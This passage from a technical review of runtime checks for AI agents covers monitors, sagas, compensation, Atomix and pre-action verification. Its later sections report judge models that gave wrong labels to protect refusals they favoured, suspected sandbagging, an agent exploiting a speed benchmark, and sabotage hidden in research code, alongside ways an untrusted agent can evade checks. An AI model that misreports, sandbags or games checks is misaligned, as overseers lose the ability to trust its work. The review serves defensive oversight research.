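| Reconsider at 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping at 10% prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but also most of the work. Stopping at 50% was worse than AgentSpec on both measures. Telling the agent to reconsider was a more useful compromise. The paper's headline figure of 80.4% task completion for that setting is relative to the completion rate with no monitor (47.74% divided by 59.38%).

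In seven simulated driving scenarios, the monitor predicted every collision or traffic violation between 0.77 and 38.66 seconds ahead when the alarm was set to go off above a predicted risk of 30%. With the limit at 70%, it predicted only one of the seven. The scenarios came from a collection known to produce violations, so these results reveal little about false alarms. In one scenario, the predicted risk of a collision was 42% even with a clear road ahead, so a 30% limit would set off the alarm there too.

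Estimating the probabilities also takes a lot of data. In one worked example with ten states, keeping the error within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 1,087 recorded moves from a state, but the state in question had only 400. An error of 5 points matters when the limit is 5%, because an estimated risk of 4% could really be 9%.

No finite run can settle a property such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Instead of returning "inconclusive" for such properties, Fischer's monitor builds a Markov chain from the current run alone and returns true or false with a measure of confidence. The confidence depends on how much better this chain fits the run than any chain that would give the opposite verdict.

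Suppose a service has answered 300 requests in a row, and no possible event has a probability below 1%. If requests could go unanswered for ever, the probability of 300 straight answers would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evidence therefore favours, by about 20 to 1, the claim that every request is eventually answered. The 1% minimum has to be established separately, and if rarer events are possible, 300 answers are much weaker evidence.

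### When conditions change

All these methods take something as fixed, and what goes wrong when it changes differs:

| Method | What has to stay the same | What happens if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| List of outcomes | what the shop accepts | a new refund policy makes good results false or bad ones true |
| Noisy sensor | the success rate and the sensor's error rates | if the gripper now succeeds only half the time, one "not held" leaves a 5% chance that the part is held, not 33% |
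| Wald's test | the normal rate, with independent attempts | heavier parts may cause alarms although the gripper is sound |
| Betting monitor | the limits on each score; the average trend may change, since that is what it tests | wrong limits remove the false-alarm guarantee |
| Measured (p, δ, k) rate | the models, the mix of tasks and how the agents are connected | the old rate no longer applies |
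| Pro²Guard | the chance of each move between states | risk estimates go out of date without any warning |
| Fischer's monitor | the same chain throughout the run | old observations support a verdict about a system that no longer exists |

A stable average success rate is not always enough to keep false alarms within a monitor's limit. Suppose a gripper works perfectly on 90% of days and fails at every attempt on the other 10%, when the air pressure is low. Its long-run success rate is 90%, as promised, but a betting monitor that starts afresh each morning will sound the alarm on 10% of days, twice its 5% limit. Ville's inequality requires the chance of success on the next attempt to be at least 90% given everything seen so far, and after two failures on a bad day that chance is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point with an example in which a single coin toss decides every result.

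Bhardwaj proposes a model of gradual change in which an agent's behaviour drifts away from the contract at a rate α while corrections pull it back at a rate γ, so the drift settles around α/γ. The experiments in the successor paper do not estimate these rates, so a shop cannot yet use the formula to work out how long a measured success rate stays valid.

Change-point detection is the usual statistical tool for a shifting baseline. It raises an alarm when a measured quantity moves away from its earlier pattern, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for deployed models. In a classic version from the 1950s, the score works like Wald's but never falls below zero, so three straight failures always trigger the gripper's alarm, even after a thousand successes. But this floor also means that false alarms will recur as long as the monitor runs, so its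 operator has to choose an alarm level that balances their frequency against the delay in noticing a real fault.

A detected change may also be harmless. When a shop switches its agent to a new model, the share of complaints that end in a voucher may jump even though every outcome is still on the list. The shop then needs new records before it can judge the agent's success rate again. The check that order 1007 received exactly 40.00 needs no records, so it can run from the first refund.

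## What should happen after a check fails?

A failed check shows that the expected and observed effects differ, but not why. The first step is to find the cause, because repeating an action that worked can do more harm than the mismatch. After that, the response depends mostly on whether anything can undo the effect, and what that would take.

### What caused the mismatch?

Suppose the postcondition for order 1007 requires a refunded total of exactly 40.00 and the verdict is false. The fault may lie with the action, the declared effect or the observation, or someone else may have changed the order:

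| Cause | Example | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action | the service refunded 0.40 | the order and the payment log both show 0.40 | refund the missing 39.60 |
| The declared effect | the check ignores a refund of 10.00 from last month, so the total is 50.00 | the 10.00 record is older than the agent's request | correct the check and leave the refund alone |
| The observation | the query reached an old copy of the order, which shows 0.00 | a later query shows 40.00 | look again |
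| Another party's change | a colleague refunded 10.00 in the same minute, so the total is 50.00 | the 10.00 record carries the colleague's name | keep both refunds and reread the order before going on |

Sending the same refund request again would be wrong in all four cases. It would add another 0.40 in the first and overpay the customer by 40.00 in the others.

A mismatch at 50.00 can come from either a badly written check or a colleague's refund, so the verifier needs the individual refund records to tell which one caused it.

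After a failed check, it makes sense to start with read-only steps. The verifier can query the order again after the usual delay, preferably by another route, and then find out who made each change. Next, it can compare the postcondition with the customer's message and the order's history. If the mismatch remains, the action probably caused it. If there isn't enough evidence to tell, the verifier should change its verdict to unknown.

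### Matching the response to the effect

| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Look again | the observation may be late or wrong |
| Retry | the fault is temporary, and a second request cannot cause a duplicate |
| Advise the agent | the agent has another way forward, and a poor choice would do little harm |
| Replan | the remaining steps no longer suit the situation, as when PLANEX found no true kernel |
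| Compensate | the effect is real, and a later action can offset it |
| Roll back | the earlier state is still available, and nobody has built on the change |
| Stop | further actions could add to the harm, and the present state is safe to leave |
| Ask a person | the cause is unclear, or the choice needs authority that the agent lacks |

Once the verifier has confirmed that an action went wrong, the choice narrows according to the kind of effect:

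| Effect | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | an edit to a draft that only the agent uses | roll back and try again |
| Compensable | a flight booking with a cancellation fee | repair or complete the task if that costs less than cancelling, otherwise compensate |
| Irreversible | an email that the customer has read | stop further emails, tell a person and perhaps send a correction |

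An effect can move down this table over time. A booking may be free to cancel today but cost the full fare next week, so taking too long to diagnose the failure can also cost money.

After the refund of 0.40, the customer is still owed 39.60. The agent doesn't need to roll back or retry the first refund. It has to request a second one of 3,960, because the service counts in cents, and then check that refund too.

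### Sagas

Database designers dealt with half-finished work long before agent developers did. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, so that all of them take effect or none do. It usually locks the data until the transaction ends, which holds up other users if the work takes hours. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a task into smaller transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which finishes and releases its data before the next one starts.

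They called the whole sequence a saga. Each step has a compensating transaction, so C1 offsets T1, C2 offsets T2 and so on. The last step needs none if the saga ends with it. The database then guarantees one of two sequences:

```
everything works:        T1, T2, ..., Tn
failure after step j:    T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1
```

If the fourth step fails, j is 3 and the database runs C3, C2 and C1. It works backwards because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

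The database can also recover forwards if it has stored a save-point, a copy of the program's state between two steps. Suppose it takes a save-point after T2, completes T3 and crashes during T4. It cancels the unfinished T4, runs C3 to return to the save-point, and then reruns T3 and T4. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend purely forward recovery, with a save-point before every step, for simple tasks that always eventually succeed, such as calculating interest on every account in a bank.

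When a saga releases data early and later fails, other people may already have seen and used its results. A compensation therefore has to deal with whatever has changed in the meantime.

### A flight without a hotel

For example, a traveller might have 1,000 in an account and want to book a hotel and a flight that costs 300. The flight has 40 free seats, and the airline charges 50 for a cancellation.

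| Event | Traveller's account | Free seats |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 40 |
| T1: the agent books the flight | 700 | 39 |
| Another passenger books a seat | 700 | 38 |
| T2: the hotel booking fails | 700 | 38 |
| C1: the agent cancels the flight | 950 | 39 |

Neither number returns to its starting value, because the traveller has lost the fee and the other passenger still has a seat. Garcia-Molina and Salem use a similar case to explain why a compensation cannot simply write back the old number of seats. Writing back 40 here would remove the other passenger's booking from the count.

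C1 is an action like any other, so it can fail silently and needs its own postcondition:

- The traveller's flight booking has the status "cancelled".
- The airline has repaid exactly 250, once.
- The other passenger's booking is unchanged.

A check that requires the account to return to 1,000 would raise a false alarm, while one that searches only for the word "cancelled" would miss a repayment that never arrived.

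Before it runs C1, the agent must also confirm that T2 failed. A database undoes the changes of a failed transaction, but a hotel's booking service may return an error after it has reserved the room. Cancelling the flight would then leave the traveller with a hotel room but no flight. Even if the room is unavailable, booking another hotel may be cheaper than cancelling the flight, for example if the other hotel costs 20 more and cancelling would lose 50.

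If a bug in C1 stops it from finishing, running it again will probably hit the same bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having a second version of the code that does the job differently, or asking a programmer to repair the first. They concede that manual repair is inelegant but call it practical, since the saga holds no locks while it waits and so does not delay anyone else. The wait may still be a problem for the traveller if the airline's cancellation deadline is tonight.

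### SagaLLM: compensation as part of planning

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of language-model agents. In its main example, models draft an itinerary and the user approves it. SagaLLM then turns the flight, hotel and train bookings into five steps, each with a cancellation as its compensation.

SagaLLM stores three kinds of information outside the models: the application's data, a log of what each agent did and why, and a graph of which steps depend on which. If a booking for a trip fails, SagaLLM uses the graph to determine what else to cancel, and the models replan only the affected part of the trip. Separate validation agents check the work. Serious failures trigger compensations, while minor ones, such as a missing detail, are corrected. SagaLLM also records the results to improve later attempts.

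Chang and Geng argue that models need this outside record because they lose track of facts during replanning. In one scheduling problem, friends must reach a wedding by 3:00, and at 1:00 an accident triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 responded by sending the driver, Pat, to the airport at 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. With a log of completed actions, the calculation is simple. If Pat left the airport at 12:50 on a 40-minute drive and is still affected by the traffic, the new journey time is:

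```
10 minutes driven + 3 × 30 minutes remaining = 100 minutes
```

Pat arrives at 2:30, in time for the wedding. If Pat's car has already passed the accident, nothing changes and it arrives at 1:30.

The evidence for SagaLLM itself is limited. Chang and Geng describe how four language models handled four scheduling problems in March 2025, but they report no success rates. "Compensation" in these problems means changing a timetable, so the experiments do not show whether SagaLLM can cancel a real booking correctly.

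### Robust Agent Compensation: recovery outside the model

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the booking program, choose the compensations and fill in their inputs. RAC leaves the agent as it is and adds ordinary code around its tools. The code logs every call, and when one returns an error it works through these steps:

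1. Retry, if the error looks temporary.
2. Ask a language model for an alternative call, and try that.
3. If both fail, run the compensations for the logged actions in reverse order.
4. Give the agent a report of what happened, so that it can decide how to continue.

A developer can list the compensation for each tool, or the tool's description can name it in an extra field that Perera and colleagues propose for the Model Context Protocol. Otherwise, RAC still relies on a language model to identify the compensation, as it did in most of the experiments.

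The team compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two ordinary agents built in LangGraph, a common agent framework. One of the ordinary agents had extra instructions on how to recover. τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, counts a task as a success if the agent completes it or properly declines it. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM had a success rate of 100% and RAC 99%, but SagaLLM completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%.

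Three further tests contained failures that the task description did not mention. The first number in each cell is the count of successful runs out of three with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the second is the count with GPT-5.4:

| Test | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
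| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but with the stronger model it failed every run in the last row, which most resembles a saga. A correct run there has to cancel two flights. With Gemini, RAC ran an average of 15 compensations, perhaps because the agent kept booking again after each rollback.

Perera and colleagues mainly criticize SagaLLM for returning to planning after an unexpected error, because the new plan can fail too. When they removed the limits on one test with permanent failures, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, used 5 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. However, the published SagaLLM code did not run, and the team had to repair it without help from its developers, so the repairs may have caused some of the trouble. RAC used more tokens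 than SagaLLM in the test with three flights (189,000 compared with 95,000), although it finished in less than half the time.

RAC's procedure also has gaps that a postcondition check could fill. It normally starts when a tool reports an error, so a flight booked for the wrong day would not trigger it unless the developer has written a prompt that looks for such mistakes. It retries without first checking whether the original call took effect. It marks a step as compensated once the cancelling call returns, without confirming that the money was repaid. And if one compensation fails, the published algorithm returns an error without undoing the remaining steps.

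The riskiest assumption is that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues made it because a harmless command, such as printing a line of text, has no opposite, and raising an error each time would be a nuisance. But sending an email has no opposite either, so the assumption would wrongly treat it as having no side effects.

### Holding effects back

Compensation starts after the effect is already out in the world. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, instead delay some effects until it is clear that the rest of the task has worked. Atomix sits between the agent and its tools, and a developer assigns each tool to a class:

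| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task succeeds | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, possibly at a cost | hotel reservation | Atomix runs it at once | the reservation stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | writing a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible | confirmation email | Atomix holds the email | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

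Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through immediately and return real confirmations. The email goes into a queue, and the agent receives a message saying so. When no more calls are due, the program that runs the agent "seals" the group of calls, after which nobody can add to it.

Atomix still has to make sure that earlier work won't interfere. It numbers the groups and keeps a marker for each resource, such as a customer order or a file. The marker moves forward only when all earlier groups that touch the resource have finished. If group 5 is changing order 1007 and group 6 is due to email the customer about it, group 6 waits. If group 5 then changes something that group 6 has already read, Atomix cancels group 6 and restarts it with the new data. A group working only on order 1008 does not wait.

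Just before release, Atomix can run a test supplied by the developer. This test is the natural place for postcondition checks on the bookings, since Atomix does not check whether the bookings are for the right day. For order 1007, the test could query the refund and release the customer's email only if the total has risen by 40.00. The email's delivery needs a separate check after release, because it cannot be observed while the message is still in the queue.

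Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which an email should not have gone out, for instance because another tool had failed or the agent had read old data:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restoring the agent's saved state and replaying its steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

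In matching trials where the email should have gone out, every method sent all 500 emails. The results support the paper's two criticisms of earlier methods, that a saga cannot unsend an email and that replaying saved steps can send it twice. Two other established methods also prevented every mistaken email, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Holding effects back improved task completion less. On 30 retail tasks with faults in 30% of calls, an agent using Atomix finished 57% without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects. Replay finished 53%, and the difference could easily be chance. Six other methods finished between 0% and 7%. The "saga" in these comparisons was a simple version that Mohammadi and colleagues wrote, so the figures do not apply directly to SagaLLM or RAC. They suggest that SagaLLM's plan checks could run just before Atomix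 releases an effect.

### Effects that cannot wait

Some actions have to happen immediately because the next step needs their result. An agent cannot plan around a flight until the airline has confirmed it, so Atomix lets the booking through and relies on cancelling it if something fails later. Other people can see the booking in the meantime. Similarly, if the agent needs a customer's answer to finish the task, it cannot wait until the end to ask.

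When a task includes two irreversible actions, Atomix has to release them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. For example, a customer might receive an email about a bank transfer that then fails. No program that calls the tools can rule this out unless the tools let it prepare both actions and confirm them together. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which action went out.

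After a failed task, Atomix labels each effect "clean" if the compensation worked, "leaked" if something irreversible reached the outside world, and "unresolved" if a compensation failed or left a cost. The traveller's 50 fee is therefore unresolved, even though the cancellation went as planned. Sending that label to a person is useful because they can decide whether the fee is acceptable.

All of this depends on correct descriptions of the tools. In another test, giving a tool the wrong class let 17 of 200 irreversible effects escape. Atomix also cannot control an email that the agent sends without going through Atomix.

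### Should the response be binding?

The program around the agent can enforce a response, or it can send the agent a message and leave the decision to the model. In RAC, the code runs compensations regardless of what the model would choose. The alarms in *Outcome Monitors* are only advice, and they helped agents mainly by listing alternative tools.

The case for binding responses is that an agent may ignore advice, misread it or lose track of it in a long conversation. The model has often just made the mistake itself, and it may continue as if the action had worked. If a duplicate refund would be expensive, it is safer for the program to block the second request than to advise the agent against it.

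Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six binding responses besides allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, and roll it back. After a wrong refund, for example, the program could withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds but still let it read orders and write to colleagues. Tallam tested the component that makes these decisions, which takes a few millionths of a second, but did not test the design with a working agent. It is still unknown whether having more responses to choose from leads to better results.

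The main argument for advice is that checks are sometimes wrong. If 37% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example with faults in 1% of replies, then 63% of automatic reversals would undo a correct refund. An agent that receives advice can look at the order first. It may also have information that the check doesn't use, such as a colleague's message about a second refund.

One sensible approach is for the program to restrict the steps that could do lasting harm and leave the rest to the agent. After a failed refund check, the program would block further refunds on order 1007 until the verifier or a person decides whether the failure is real. Meanwhile, the agent could reread the order or explain the delay to the customer. This limits the harm from a false alarm, since the block delays a refund but does not reverse one.

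### Ariane 5: when the prescribed response is the danger

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. The unit's software tried to convert a large number into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number was related to horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4, the rocket the software was written for.

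The computer detected the error and, as its specification required, reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software and processed the same number. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the resulting forces tore the rocket apart.

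The failed calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The Board wrote that the error was "detected, but inappropriately handled". It concluded that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates.

The specification's designers had, in effect, diagnosed the failure in advance as a random hardware fault. For such faults, it is reasonable to shut down one unit and switch to an identical one, but a design error affects both. In the same way, handing a failed refund to a second copy of the agent won't help if both send 40 to a service that counts in cents. The misreading of the diagnostic data also resembles the error by Wu's personal assistant, which turned an error message into a news report.

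The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. That advice suits a rocket, which can't safely pause in flight, better than a shop, where a refund can usually wait an hour. But some agent tasks also have points where stopping is dangerous. An agent that stops after booking a flight but before booking a hotel leaves the traveller with a ticket, nowhere to sleep and an approaching cancellation deadline. Its shutdown procedure should at least alert someone who can finish or cancel the trip.

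## Can postcondition checks oversee an agent that is not trusted?

A postcondition check can catch a wrong refund regardless of the agent's motives, as long as the agent does not control the check. It cannot show what the agent intended or detect harm that the postcondition does not cover.

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent's mistakes are honest. An agent may also be careless about the check, for example by skipping it near the end of a long task. Or it may deliberately choose a harmful action that will pass the check.

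### Who declares, acts, observes and judges?

Somebody has to declare the expected effect, take the action, observe the result and judge whether the two match. The agent takes the action. If it fills another role as well, the check on order 1007 gets weaker:

| Role | Who could fill it instead of the agent | What can go wrong if the agent fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the effect | the shop's own code, using the amount in the customer's request | the agent declares "a refund record exists", which is true even if the service refunds 0.40 |
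| Observe the result | a program with its own login to the payment company's records | the agent supplies a total of 40.00 that it never looked up |
| Judge the match | code that compares the two numbers | the agent counts an unanswered query as a success |

An agent that fills all the roles is only reporting on its own work, and such reports are often wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for cases where a developer objected to something the agent did. They found seven kinds of problem, one of which concerns how agents report progress.

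Having the same agent act and check its own work is a problem even when the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. If it misreads order 1070 as 1007, it will change the wrong order and then check that same wrong order, so the check will miss the error.

Having a second model judge the outcome helps less than it seems to, because two models often fail on the same tasks. A model's verdict can also depend on what it expects the verdict to cause. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models labelled transcripts of another model refusing a task. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the judges learned that this label would be used to train models against refusals that the judges considered ethically important. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%, while models from other companies stayed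 below 15%. When the experimenters reversed which label would discourage the refusals, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell to 3.3%.

A shop can avoid this problem for the refund amount by using ordinary code to compare 0.40 with 40.00. If a model has to judge something less definite, such as the tone of an email, it is safer not to tell the model what will happen as a result of each verdict.

### What does a passed check support?

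A verdict of true is evidence that one action had its declared effect. If the customer receives exactly 40.00, the agent may have refunded the money because the customer was owed it, or because it expected somebody to look. The records are the same in both cases, so comparing them with the postcondition cannot show which reason the agent had.

The agent could also issue a correct refund and send the customer's address to an outsider. Sending the address changes nothing in the shop's database, so even a frame condition that covered the whole database would hold. The shop therefore has to limit where the agent can send data, or at least log what it sends.

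A correct refund on order 1007 is weak evidence that an unchecked refund on order 1008 is also correct. If the shop checks a random tenth of its refunds and the agent issues 20 wrong ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. That holds only if the agent can't predict which refunds the shop will check. If it can, it may issue all 20 among the refunds that won't be checked.

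### The case for checking before the action

In *Look Before You Leap* (September 2026), Althoubi argues that checks after an action are resource-intensive and often miss silent failures. A test passes if it doesn't cover the damaged part of a file, a reviewing model may overlook a subtle error, and a person can't keep up with a fast agent. Rolling back doesn't help either if it starts only when an error appears. Althoubi instead proposes a lightweight, deterministic check before the action that refuses it if its target is unclear. The check can wrongly refuse an action, but that sets the agent back only a step, whereas a silent failure may go unnoticed.

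Althoubi tested this idea on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system. Four fifths of them were deliberately invalid. The verifier checked the syntax, whether the named program existed and whether the program's help text listed the options used:

| What the verifier checked | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and program name | 50.0% | 0% |
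| Syntax, program name and all options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping one ambiguous kind of option | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All the false alarms came from options that the program accepted but the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. The last row shows fewer false alarms with no drop in detection, but this test could not have shown a drop, because none of the invalid commands used the kind of option that the verifier skipped. False alarms would be a bigger share of alarms in ordinary use. If 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, only about 12% of alarms would be correct, even with a false alarm rate of 7.0%. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warning the agent about doubtful options.

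The second experiment applied 640 edits to 224 Python files, some of which had changed since the agent supposedly read them. Edits by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52", silently corrupted 99.1% of the files after a shift of one line. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one in 12.7% of cases, even in unchanged files, because two functions had the same name. Edits that quoted the old code never went to the wrong place when the program required an exact and unique match. If the code had moved or changed too much, the edit failed with an error.

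Althoubi's own editing program also accepts a near match if it is clearly better than any other. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for a more permissive method.

The same protection could apply to refund requests. If the request must contain the customer's name as well as the order number, the service can refuse a refund on order 1007 when the name belongs to order 1070. But the name has to come from the customer's message, because if the agent looked it up on order 1007, it would match the wrong order and the check would pass.

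These checks aren't meant to stop a hostile agent. Althoubi assumes "a buggy or hallucinating agent, not a malicious one", and leaves agents that game the check to a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. A valid command that deletes the shop's records would pass, because the check doesn't test whether an action is a good idea. The tests also give little evidence of how often such mistakes occur, since they included only 42 commands and nine edits from a real model, all of them valid.

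### What only a later check can observe

Before the refund, a verifier can confirm that order 1007 exists and has 40.00 left to refund. It cannot detect a payment of 0.40, a duplicate email or a change to another order, because none of these has happened yet. If the tool's description is wrong, the verifier can discover this only from the result.

Althoubi's criticism applies to tests and reviewers that may never check the damaged place. It is weaker against a postcondition that specifies the place and the expected value. In the editing experiment, Althoubi used a similar comparison to count silent failures, checking each edited file against the file that a correct edit would have produced. Programmers rarely have that file in advance, but a shop knows what the refunded total should be.

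The criticism about timing still applies. If an untrusted agent emails customer data to a stranger, a check that runs afterwards cannot get the data back. For irreversible actions, the shop needs a check beforehand or a way to hold the effect back, as Atomix does with emails.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for agents. Their August survey sorts checks by whether they run before, during or after execution of the agent's plan. A check after each refund counts as "during" if the agent still has work to do. Here is how the three compare for a shop:

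| When | Example | What it can prevent | How harm can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | prove that no path in the plan refunds more than the customer paid | all the harm that the rule covers | the rule or the description of a tool is wrong |
| During execution | block a second refund, or read the total after each one | the next harmful step | the agent finds a route that no rule covers |
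| After execution | compare the day's refunds with the payment company's records | a repeat of the same harm | the harm has already happened |

The evidence on checks before execution gives reason for caution. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning of between 24.8% and 34.2% of planning problems when translating them from ordinary language into a formal one. If a model mistranslates the shop's refund rule, the program will prove that the plan obeys the wrong rule.

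The survey calls monitoring during execution the most mature approach, although such monitoring guarantees only single steps or short stretches. It cites a study of household agents in which unsafe actions fell by 65.37%. That figure matches the Pro²Guard experiment, where the agents also completed fewer tasks.

In another study, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions in simulated customer service. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". A high blocking rate can also mislead because an agent can try repeatedly. If each unsafe attempt independently has a 6% chance of getting through, there is a 46% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed, and the chance may be higher for an agent that learns from each refusal.

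A shop that blocks an unsafe refund therefore also needs to count how often the agent tries again in a different way. After a few blocked attempts, it would be safer to withdraw the agent's access to refunds than to keep judging each attempt separately.

The survey reports these numbers with low confidence. It rates seven of its nine main claims at its lowest level of certainty, and the claim about the verifier tax rests on a single study.

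### Protecting the contracts

A separate verifier is little use if someone can rewrite the contract it reads. Changing "the total rises by exactly 40.00" to "a refund record exists" would let almost any wrong refund pass, even if the agent and the verifier were unchanged.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, studied this problem in a system that hides risky tools from an agent. The system reads each tool's contract and reveals a risky tool only if the task needs it and the user has authorised it. The agent cannot call a hidden tool, even if a malicious message tells it to. But the system relies entirely on the contracts for information about the tools, so a false contract can make it reveal the wrong one. They found that the declared preconditions and effects needed more protection than the tool's risk label.

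Their defence, ContractGuard, published in June 2026, has three layers:

- It accepts a contract only if a trusted party has signed it.
- It compares the contract with a trusted copy and restores anything that differs.
- It compares the tool's output with the declared effects and discards any effect that the contract doesn't mention.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested ContractGuard in a simulation with 100 tools, eight of them high-risk. For each high-risk tool, they searched through 256 combinations of changes that an attacker could make. With no protection, or with only the first one or two layers, they found at least one combination that exposed the tool for seven of the eight tools. With all three layers, they found none. The task legitimately allowed the eighth tool, so its use did not count as an attack. They also found a gap in an earlier version of ContractGuard through the search and then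 fixed it.

In repeat tests with six commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.8, one type of attack succeeded in 100% of trials without ContractGuard and another in 88%. Neither succeeded in any trial with all three ContractGuard layers. When the contracts were honest, ContractGuard removed no tools and every task still finished.

The result of zero holds only for the kinds of change simulated, and only while the trusted copy is intact. If the agent has permission to edit that copy, the protection is gone. A signature shows only who approved a contract, so a careless postcondition with a valid signature will still pass.

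An undeclared effect is easy to discard in a simulation because it is an entry in the agent's record. Discarding that entry would not undo what a real tool has done, just as rejecting a reply in ToolGate does not.

### Can outcome checks detect sabotage?

In late November 2026, several developers accused Anthropic's Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning work. One post comparing Claude's results with another model's reached 1.2 million views. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), Anthropic denied having trained Claude to sabotage work but admitted that it had hidden limits on research in its Fable 5 model in June.

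Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, tested a narrower question. The study gave the coding agent Claude Code the same tasks with different descriptions of what would happen to its code. The updated version graded 855 sessions, as Zafar (2026) reports in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, under four descriptions:

- the task alone
- the code will become training data for a new model
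- the code will become training data, and no human will review it
- the code will become training data, and a senior engineer will review every line and sign it off by name

The agent's own report did not count towards the grade. In the KernelBench tasks, Claude Code had to rewrite part of a program so that it ran faster on a graphics processor. A session passed only if the new code compiled, matched the original's output on newly generated inputs and ran faster. In the other task, the agent had to repair a planted bug in nanoGPT, a small program for training language models. The grader ran the repaired program and checked that its loss, a measure of prediction error, fell within the range for the program without the bug.

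With a 60-minute limit, about nine in ten KernelBench sessions passed under each description. When the description ruled out human review, sessions took 25% longer and used 22% more turns than when the agent was given only the task. Claude Code repaired the nanoGPT bug in all 162 sessions.

らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an earlier run with a 20-minute limit. The pass rate fell from 92% with the task alone to 69% when the description said nobody would review the code. In a rerun on 36 new tasks, the relative gap shrank from 25% to 7%, with a range from a 25% drop to an 11% rise, so the remaining gap could be chance. The time limit may explain part of the first gap, because it cut off more sessions under some descriptions than under others. A failed outcome check can therefore look like sabotage when the agent has only run out of time.

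These results are evidence that these descriptions did not cause a large drop in quality on these tasks, but smaller effects are still possible. Even 162 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.8%, and a harder bug might have better revealed any difference between the descriptions.

Work of very different quality can also meet the same pass mark. Code that runs 1% faster than the original passes, as does code that runs twice as fast, so an agent could hold back most of its ability and still pass. In the nanoGPT task, the accepted loss ranged from 1.361 to 1.511, and the typical repaired program in the early version of the study scored 1.461, so a repair that made the program slightly worse could still pass.

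The extra turns don't settle the question either. Du notes that sandbagging (deliberately working below one's ability) would normally involve less work. The agent may have used the extra turns to check its code, but Du leaves the cause open.

An outcome check can also miss a serious fault. The company Wafer reports in *Case Study* (2026) that its agent's code for a KernelBench task seemed to run 104 times as fast as the original. The code was reading meaningless data, but it passed every check until Wafer added one that tested whether the same input always gave the same output. Wafer treats this as a model exploiting its test, but the earlier checks would have passed the code whatever caused the fault. In an experiment by Anthropic, a model secretly changed the work while the run appeared successful.

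Reading the code is another way to look for sabotage, but it is not yet reliable. *research sabotage in ml codebases* tested how well models and people could find sabotage planted in research code. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. Its first proposed fix addressed the sabotage in 42% of cases, and at least one of its top five fixes did in 53%. Newer models may do better. But even an auditor that found every planted fault would not show whether an agent had introduced a similar fault on purpose.

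### What makes a check independent evidence?

A passed check is strong evidence only if a wrong action would probably have failed it. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and every check below passes 99% of correct refunds:

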